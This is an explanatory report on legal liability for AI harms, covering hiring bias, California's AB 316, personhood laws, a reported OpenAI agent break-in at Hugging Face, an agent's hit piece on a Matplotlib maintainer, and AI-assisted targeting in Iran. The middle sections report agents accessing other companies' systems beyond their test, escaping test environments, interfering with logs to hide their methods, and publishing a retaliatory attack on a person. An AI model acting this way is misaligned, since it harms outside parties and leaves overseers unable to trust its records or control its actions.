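Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because Mobley had not alleged enough to show intent. She allowed claims of disparate impact, which do not require intent. These claims concern hiring methods that exclude one group much more often than another without a good business reason. For example, if a program advances 200 of 1,000 white applicants and 140 of 1,000 Black applicants, the Black applicants' rate is 70 per cent of the white applicants' rate, which is below the 80 per cent that American regulators use as a rough warning level for race and sex.

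In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday did the screening. Workday denies discriminating and says that employers control their own hiring decisions.

### Bias in software and in people

An employer deciding whether to use screening software needs to know how biased its existing process is. In a study published in 2022, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied a good deal between employers.

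Jiafu An and colleagues ran a similar experiment on language models in 2025, using about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave Black men lower scores than equally qualified white men, and women higher scores than men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

These gaps are about the same size, so the experiments give no strong reason to think that either software or people are fairer. The comparison is imperfect because some of the large employers may already have used software to screen applications, and the language models are now old.

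In another experiment, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found in 2024 that models for matching CVs to jobs favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of tests. This figure counts every test in which those names had any advantage, however small. A program that preferred them by one point in every test would score 100 per cent, so a high figure does not necessarily mean that the bias is much worse.

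Having a person make the final decision may not remove bias introduced by an AI. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, 528 people chose between job candidates. Without AI advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured candidates of one race, they chose those candidates up to 90 per cent of the time.

Software is easier to test for bias than a recruiter. A company can run the same CV through a program under 1,000 different names in an afternoon, whereas a recruiter would soon notice the repetition. If nobody runs the test, a biased program can reject people at every employer that uses it.

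### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove whatever else the claim requires, such as carelessness or discrimination.

DLA Piper lists three kinds of evidence that defendants can still use. The examples here are invented:

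- **Causation.** A hospital's biased software rejects an applicant for a nursing job, but she has no nursing licence and the hospital would have turned her down anyway.
- **Foreseeability.** A customer spends an hour tricking a dealer's chatbot into offering him a car for $1, and the dealer says it could not have expected this.
- **Comparative fault.** A shop shows that the developer of its chatbot knew about a fault and did not fix it, so the developer should bear part of the loss.

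If liability depends on foreseeability, a company that may not use the defence "the AI did it" could bring it back in another form by saying "we could not have known that the AI would do it". This is often true of a particular sentence the AI produces.

How much this helps a company depends on what it has to foresee. The Hamm court did not require the clinic to predict the chatbot's exact words, because it was obvious that patients would ask about the doctors' qualifications and that a chatbot might invent an answer. The court did not decide what would happen if a user had provoked the error with a leading question. Californian courts are not bound by German decisions, but if they reason the same way, a company will have little excuse for wrong answers to ordinary questions.

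### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Some American states have passed laws that bar AI systems from being legal persons, meaning entities that can own property, make contracts and be sued.

| State | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and parts of the natural environment |
| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | Excludes AI from the legal definition of a "person" |
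| Utah | Law, 2024 | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Ohio | Bill introduced in 2025 | Declares AI non-sentient, bars it from owning property, managing a company or marrying, and makes its owner or user responsible for harm |

The three laws would have changed little in the cases so far. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of a website and the Hamm court treated it as a technical tool, and neither needed such a law to do so. Recognising the chatbot as a person would not necessarily have spared Air Canada liability, because the airline is also responsible for its employees, who are people.

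The three laws could matter if companies tried to move their liabilities onto AI systems. Suppose a company registered its AI sales agent as a legal person with £1,000 in the bank, and the agent caused a customer to lose £50,000. If only the agent were liable, the customer could recover at most £1,000. Denying AI systems personhood prevents this, but the laws do not stop a company from attempting something similar, as it already can, by setting up a subsidiary with few assets.

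They also do not specify who should pay instead. Ohio's bill does, and would change more on this point than the others. Its declaration that AI is not sentient adds nothing to that provision, because companies are legal persons even though they have no feelings. Separate arguments for giving AI some legal standing do not depend on excusing the companies that use it.

### Small organisations that rent a model

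Most of these rulings fit the principle that whoever gains from delegating work to AI should bear the cost of its errors. Schneier gives a good argument for it. If a company were liable for its employees' mistakes but not for its AI's, it would have a reason to replace its employees even when the AI did worse work.

The principle looks harsher when applied to a physiotherapist who rents a chatbot for £40 a month. She cannot inspect the model, and the supplier can change it overnight. If the chatbot gives a patient false information that costs him £5,000, she could owe him more than she would pay to rent it for ten years. Contracts for business software often cap what the customer can recover from the supplier, and hers may too. PYMNTS reports that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators, so the cap would not reduce what she owes the patient.

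The Hamm case partly answers this objection. Aesthetify had not built its chatbot, but as soon as it received a complaint, it had the chatbot switched off and then changed. The changes were an instruction to give neutral answers about specialist qualifications and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The filter presumably also stopped the chatbot from describing the clinic's real specialists, but that was a minor drawback. Nobody had to understand how the model worked internally, and the court concluded that the clinic could have done the same before launch. The physiotherapist could likewise test the questions patients are most likely to ask, and restrict the chatbot to booking appointments if it answered them wrongly.

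This does not work when each output looks reasonable and the fault is visible only across many of them. Suppose that screening software advances 20 per cent of white applicants and 14 per cent of equally qualified Black applicants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, an employer would need about 600 applicants from each group. An employer that gets 60 from each group a year would need ten years of records. A supplier with 1,000 such customers could collect enough data in four days, if it knew the applicants' race. It could also test the software with invented CVs before selling it.

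A small organisation that deploys a chatbot can reasonably answer for mistakes it could have found by asking the chatbot obvious questions, but the supplier should bear the cost of faults that only it could find or repair. In either case, the deployer should be the first place a customer or applicant can go for an explanation or a correction, because an outsider may not know which company supplied the model.

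Existing law can sometimes achieve this. If Mobley wins on the agent theory, rejected applicants will be able to claim directly from the supplier, which also helps when the employer has no money. Under AB 316, a deployer can still ask a court to assign part of the fault to the supplier. Suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover these claims. If the claims cost them £60 a year per customer, the physiotherapist's rent would rise from £40 to £45 a month, which is easier for her to plan for than a £5,000 bill.

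The comparison with dogs supports making suppliers share the liability. A dog's owner did not design it but chose to keep it, and is responsible for controlling it. The breeder cannot change the dog's temperament after selling it, but an AI supplier can change a model while hundreds of small businesses are using it.

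## AI agents that broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test OpenAI was running. Other developers have since disclosed similar events. A person who did this on purpose would be committing a crime. It is much less clear who answers for the agents, because nobody at OpenAI asked them to break in.

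Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with the models the public downloads. The company was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. The only certain loss is the cost of investigating and cleaning up, which some kinds of liability don't cover.

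The chain of responsibility is unusually short because OpenAI developed the models, deployed them and, as their user, set their task. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center warns, in Farrar's article, that nobody can easily reconstruct the decisions behind a harm when an agent splits its task among thousands of others. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, of which about 700 took part in the break-in. But because OpenAI launched them all, it hardly matters which agent did what when deciding who is responsible.

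A victim also has to know that a break-in happened. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), when Anthropic found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, two of the three had not noticed. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report such incidents and repair the harm.

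### The problem of intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

It is hard to find anyone who fits that description. The law treats an agent as software, so the agent cannot be a defendant and any intention it might have is not recognised. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, points out that a rogue agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authority. OpenAI can be a defendant, but a company's intentions normally come from the people who work for it, and none of them appears to have wanted access to Hugging Face.

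Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns in Stanciuc's article that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, without anyone being legally liable.

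Cohen and colleagues think the law may apply more broadly than that. One part of the statute covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it tests a model's hacking skills with safeguards turned off and some connection to outside networks. But under that provision the access must still be intentional, and recklessness is enough only for the damage.

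Their two precedents are limited in the same way, because both defendants deliberately acted on other people's systems, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student who wanted his self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread across university and military computers and did more damage than he had planned. In a 2021 case, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that the company chose to send and that allegedly damaged a car.

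Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that repetition changes this. The first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they were capable of it, but after several incidents no company can. The argument is persuasive about knowledge of the risk, but it doesn't show that a company knew a particular test would end in a break-in, and criminal law usually separates knowing that something will happen from knowing that it might. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson he would not look to the current statute for these incidents.

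In June President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. The order can increase the number of investigations, but prosecutors must still prove everything the statute requires.

### The FTC's reply

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, thinks that talk of what the agents wanted lets companies avoid blame. He said on 25 September that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*).

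Ferguson's argument works well for a criminal who orders an agent to steal passwords. But OpenAI told its agents to complete a test, and they did something else. To cover that case, Ferguson needs the broader principle that whoever starts a powerful tool is responsible for what it does, even if they did not ask for it. Most people would hold a builder responsible if his crane dropped a load in the garden next door, but courts often would not unless he had been careless.

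The FTC has an easier task than a prosecutor because the law it enforces does not require intent. Under that law, a business practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency can also act against a company that breaks a public promise, such as the safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September. For a first offence, though, it can usually obtain only an order to change the practice, with fines if the company breaks it, and neither guarantees Hugging Face any money.

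By the start of October the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. The investigation reportedly covers the control of agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents left their test environments. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have brought a case yet.

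Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". They may be hard to rely on, though, because METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with logs to hide how they completed their tasks.

### Five rules for one break-in

If Hugging Face wanted OpenAI to pay for its losses, it could try five kinds of claim.

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Who pays | Main obstacle |
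|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking statute | Someone intentionally accessed the systems without permission | OpenAI, or any person who violated the statute | Nobody intended the access |
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | OpenAI if it was careless, otherwise Hugging Face | Courts often exclude purely financial loss |
| Vicarious liability | Someone working for OpenAI committed a wrong in the course of the work | OpenAI, even if it was careful | In law, the agent is not someone |
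| Product liability | A defective product caused injury or property damage | The maker or seller | OpenAI was using the models itself |
| Strict liability | OpenAI's activity caused the harm | OpenAI, even if it was careful | No court appears to have applied it to AI agents |

Both prosecutors and victims can bring cases under the hacking statute, and it fits this loss best because it expressly covers the cost of responding to a break-in. But a victim can sue only over a violation, so the problem of intent applies here too. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's own computer-access law on 29 September. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". Under AB 316, OpenAI cannot argue that its agents acted autonomously, but the group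 still has to prove whatever the computer-access law requires.

A negligence claim avoids this problem because it doesn't require proof of intent. Hugging Face could cite the reduced safeguards as evidence of carelessness. OpenAI could answer that it had to reduce them, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. The dispute would then be about how securely OpenAI had contained the test. Even a careless company may not be liable, because American courts often refuse to compensate a stranger's financial losses when nobody was hurt and nothing was physically damaged.

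If a human tester at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to get a better score, Hugging Face's obvious claim against OpenAI would be vicarious liability. OpenAI might argue that the tester had acted on his own, and Hugging Face that he was doing his job badly. Employers often lose that argument, even when they had forbidden what the employee did. When an AI agent breaks in, there is no employee whose wrong the company could answer for.

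Product liability normally requires a product that someone has sold or supplied. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would class AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. The bill might still not cover a company's own test. The EU's revised product liability directive would not help a company whose systems were broken into, because it compensates only individuals.

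Strict liability already applies to a few activities, such as blasting, that are uncommon and stay dangerous however carefully people do them. A court could add the testing of hacking agents to that group. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders.

So Weil's warning applies most strongly to criminal law. Victims have several possible ways to bring a civil claim, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm told the hearing the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to adapt. But he expects "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a clear statute. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he proposes, among other things, letting victims sue developers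 and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Ohm would reserve strict liability for serious injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, which would probably exclude the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What negligence law demands, and what it leaves to the victim

Suppose a developer plans a test that has a 2 per cent chance of causing a break-in, which would cost other companies $100 million. Better containment would cost $0.5 million and cut the chance to 1 per cent.

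The American judge Learned Hand gave a rule for such cases in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was on board to look after it. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If *B* is its cost, *L* is the loss, and the precaution lowers the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁, a careful developer takes it when

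*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L*

The right-hand side is (0.02 − 0.01) × $100 million, or $1 million. That is twice the cost of the precaution, so a developer who skips it is negligent.

The precaution leaves an expected loss of 1 per cent of $100 million, or $1 million. Who bears it depends on the rule.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the precaution | Developer's expected cost with it | Expected loss left to victims if the developer takes it |
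|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $2 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Strict liability | $2 million | $1.5 million | None |

Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to take the precaution. They differ in who pays for the damage if the agents get out anyway. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so the companies the agents break into pay, whereas under strict liability the developer does.

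The liability rule also affects whether the developer runs the test. If the test is worth $1.2 million to the developer, it is profitable under negligence, because the developer pays only for the precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would pay the full expected cost of $1.5 million, so it would cancel the test. At that cost, the test does more harm than good unless other people also benefit. Cancelling it might still be a mistake, because a test that reveals dangerous abilities before a model's release can protect many people who pay nothing for it. However, a developer that released the model untested would also be strictly liable for any harm the model caused, so strict liability doesn't simply reward companies for not testing.

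The table assumes that courts find out about every missing precaution and make a careless developer pay the whole loss. In practice, a victim has to show that the precaution would probably have prevented the break-in. This precaution halves the risk, so on those odds alone there is only a 50% chance that it would have prevented a particular break-in, and the victim would narrowly fail. Evidence of how the agents got out would usually show whether the precaution would have worked, but the developer would hold most of that evidence. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to consider what the developer could have done differently.

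### When the developer cannot pay

OpenAI could pay $100 million. A small firm that adapts someone else's model might have only $10 million, and cannot lose more than that. Without the precaution, its expected payment is 2 per cent of $10 million, or $0.2 million. The precaution costs $0.5 million, so a firm that cares only about money skips it under either rule. If its agents then break into another company's systems, the victims recover at most a tenth of their loss.

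As firms get poorer, strict liability stops encouraging the precaution sooner than negligence does. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the developer from all liability, so it is worth buying for a firm with more than $25 million (2 per cent of $25 million is $0.5 million). Under strict liability, the precaution only halves the expected payment, so the firm needs more than $50 million. A firm with $30 million would take the precaution under negligence, leaving victims an expected loss of $1 million. Under strict liability it would skip the precaution, leaving victims an expected loss of $1.4 million after they collected what the firm had. This result assumes courts always notice a missing precaution, but it is a reason not to rely on strict liability alone.

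Compulsory insurance would deal with much of the problem. If the law made every such developer carry $100 million of cover, victims could collect in full from the insurer whenever the developer was liable. Under strict liability, a fair premium would be about $2 million without the precaution and $1 million with it, plus the insurer's expenses. The small firm would then save $1 million in premiums by spending $0.5 million on the precaution. A firm that no insurer would cover would not be allowed to run the test.

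For this to work, insurers must be able to tell safer tests from riskier ones. From results alone, they would need about 2,300 tests of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk. Until there are that many, insurers would have to inspect developers' precautions and use their judgement. They would also worry about one widely used model failing at hundreds of companies in the same week. American nuclear power stations have a similar problem, and their operators must by law buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund for accidents that exceed it.

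### Two bills in Congress

The Trump administration would mostly rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. Some members of Congress want to change the law because the threat of liability deters creators only to the extent that the law holds them liable.

Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of the Senate hearing. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they were planning to. The bill would amend the hacking statute, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or should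 have known that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy says executives might go to prison.

At the hearing, Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". His bill is milder, because a developer with reasonable safeguards could avoid paying for damage. The bill would remove the hardest obstacle to a case against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might have some, and the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

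The criminal part is harder to justify. "Should have known" is a test of carelessness, and the law usually reserves prison for people who at least realised they were taking a serious risk. A fine on the company would give it much the same reason to be careful. Bailey also doubts that hacking laws are the right place for rules about AI, because those laws are supposed to apply to any technology.

Several Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about China. Joni Ernst said China would not stop if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Ernst's objection is also stronger against a pause than against liability, which makes AI developers pay for some of the damage but still lets them develop AI.

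Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In the worked example, the developer would therefore have to pay the remaining $1 million, whereas the victims would bear that loss under the Hawley-Murphy bill.

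One could object that a developer does not control how customers use its models. A rule that makes only the developer pay gives a customer little reason to avoid carelessness, such as giving an agent every password in the company and telling it to get results by any means. A court could reduce this problem by letting the developer recover part of the money from a careless customer. The draft's liability rule fits OpenAI's case better, because OpenAI was both the developer and the customer.

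### Agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a more general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They worry that a company could avoid liability that depends on intention by replacing people with AI. They would judge an AI agent by its behavior and hold responsible the people who design, deploy or use it. A court could require the agent to meet a standard of reasonable care, or presume that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

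This would turn Ohm's substitution of "employee" for "agent" into a legal rule. Anyone who uses another company's credentials can foresee entering its systems without permission. On that basis, a court could treat the agents' access as intentional, and OpenAI would answer for it much as an employer answers for an employee.

The approach is convincing for compensation, where the main issue is which of two companies should bear a loss, but less so for punishment. If a court presumed that an agent intended a crime and sent an executive to prison for it, the court would be punishing her for a state of mind that nobody had. It is also uncertain what counts as reasonable behaviour for a system that can do some things far better than a person and others much worse. Courts will face the same difficulty with driverless cars. And when a user rents an agent, a court still has to decide whether to hold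 the user or the developer responsible.

Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard group that compared New York's chatbot to a Pomeranian, do not sort AI systems by intentions either. The examples come from Farrar's article.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can readily answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
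| High risk | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners of pit bulls and Pomeranians both pay for the harm their dogs do, but pit bulls need closer regulation. People in medieval England mostly tolerated foxes and killed wolves.

Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario. That seems wrong by the group's own test, because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and was easy to find. The agents were more like pit bulls that got out of the yard. The difference matters because an owner should not be able to escape liability by losing control of the animal.

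Another rule in dog law fits these cases. Under the traditional common law, an owner is strictly liable once he knows, or has reason to know, that his dog is dangerous. People often describe this as giving every dog one free bite. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents follows the same logic, and it is a better argument for strict liability in damages than for a criminal conviction.

The analogy works less well for software that people can copy. Nobody can delete every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a village could kill a wolf. The same model can also be a harmless adviser in one office and a high-risk agent with access to the payment system in another. Regulators would have to classify each use of a model, which takes much more work than classifying breeds.

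### When nobody can find the owner

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code contribution from an AI agent because the project wanted a human contributor. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, as Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's owner later contacted him anonymously and said that the attack had not been their idea.

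If a named person had written the post, Shambaugh could have asked them to withdraw it or considered suing for defamation. But a private individual in the United States usually has to show at least that the publisher was careless about the truth, and a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. An agent's owner who did not know the post existed could deny either kind of fault. Ayres and Balkin's approach would help because a court could judge the post by what a careful writer would have checked.

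A rule about intent doesn't help a claimant who doesn't know whom to sue. Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order the website that hosted the agent's account to disclose any information it had about who was behind it. That would have taken time and money, and might have produced only a disposable email address. The agent ran on free software that anyone can install at home, so there was no obvious company to sue instead.

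In September Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a bill to help companies identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them", according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but they could help if large websites refused agents that did not identify an owner, since an agent with nowhere to publish can do less harm. However, an owner who wanted to stay hidden could pass the agent off as a person.

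Road traffic law has had the same problem with hit-and-run drivers for decades. In Britain, motor insurers pay into a fund that compensates people injured by untraceable drivers. A levy on AI developers could fund similar compensation when an untraceable agent empties someone's bank account. It would do less for Shambaugh, who mainly needed a correction from someone who could take the post down.

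## Human approval of AI-selected military targets

The usual safeguard against AI error is to have a person make the final decision. The US military said it did this in 2026, when it used AI to help choose thousands of targets in Iran. Its missiles hit a primary school on the first day of the war.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System is a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Hudson (2026) reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that it supported almost all US strikes in Iran.

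In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force lieutenant colonel Patricia Brennan writes that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. She describes Anthropic's Claude as an extra "reasoning layer" within Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but these were not necessarily the targets the military struck.

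According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said in March that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. He also said that people would always decide what to shoot and when. The speed helped American pilots, who, Brennan reports, received warnings of threats in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

There is much less evidence that the system is accurate. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software has changed since then, and the Pentagon has not published a comparable figure for the war.

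### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Other counts differ slightly.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), it had not released the findings by 26 November. The nearest thing to an official American finding is Cooper's statement in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump had earlier blamed Iran.

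In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said it had "reasonable grounds" for concluding that the strike was an indiscriminate attack, and that the United States had therefore committed a war crime. Its report, quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), describes the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and the American state of mind as reckless. The passages Anzalone quotes say that the US meant to hit that building and was reckless about whether it was civilian, which is a narrower claim than his own statement that the US intentionally targeted a school. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) points out.

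Most of what is known about AI's part comes from officials who spoke to reporters. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, which gives this sequence:

1. US databases listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base next door.
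2. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
3. Staff fed the old record into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.
4. Some users expected Maven to flag out-of-date records. It is unclear why they thought it would.
5. The pace of the opening attack left less time for further checks, and none of the military's specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

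Other accounts give AI a smaller role. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, people who spoke to Semafor blamed human error. torre.news' *Probe finds US fault in deadly Iran school strike* says that, according to The New York Times, preliminary findings made it "unlikely" that tools such as Claude were the main reason nobody rechecked the data. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, because old data could have caused the mistake and trust in Maven could have made people less likely to catch it.

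Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software caused the error, and that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

The cause is therefore still officially undetermined. There is strong evidence that an American missile hit the school and that the US was relying on an outdated record. It is uncertain how much AI contributed, and this may remain so even after the Pentagon publishes its report.

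### How long a reviewer has for each target

The following figures are an illustration, since the military has not said how many people reviewed the targets. Suppose that *n* reviewers are on duty at any time over 24 hours, and that they share 1,000 targets equally. Each target then gets

24 × 60 × *n* / 1,000 = 1.44*n*

minutes of a reviewer's time.

| Reviewers on duty | Time per target with one reviewer each | Time each person has if two check every target |
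|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | not possible |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 2,000 | 48 hours | 24 hours |

The rows for 20 and 2,000 come from an earlier Army demonstration. CSET reports that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If the smaller team also has to catch the system's mistakes, it has a hundredth of the staff time to do so.

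The real reviewers may have had longer, because the military could prepare many of its targets before the war. One person working 12 hours a day for 30 days could spend about 22 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Ten people splitting the work could spend more than three and a half hours on each. Torpey reports that Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

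### What a reviewer needs to know

Semafor points out that people working from outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Rereading the same record for longer would not have helped a reviewer. But the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a search of a minute or two could have exposed the error.

For approval to count as control, a reviewer needs at least the following:

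- The date of the evidence, including when someone last compared the site with a recent image.
- An accurate account of what the software checks. Someone who wrongly believes that it looks for stale records will skip that check herself.
- Information from outside the file, such as the 2019 analyst's notes, that could show the recommendation to be wrong.
- The power to reject or delay a target without having to prove that it is civilian.

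If an item on this list is missing, a second signature can do almost nothing to catch errors. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that a reviewer with current images catches 16 of them, while a reviewer who sees only the original file catches one. A colleague who then reads that same file will probably approve the other 19.

### Research on human oversight

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone by about 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them improved results when people were better than AI, and worsened results when AI was better.

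The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they don't show what current AI can do. But the pattern in their results still matters for targeting. If analysts really were better than Maven at identifying objects, they could have gained from using it, as long as they kept using their own judgement.

People often stop checking a machine's advice, a tendency known as automation bias. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The study was small, but it suggests that neither expertise nor a short course is enough to prevent automation bias.

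Experience helps somewhat. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists, and from about 82 per cent to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

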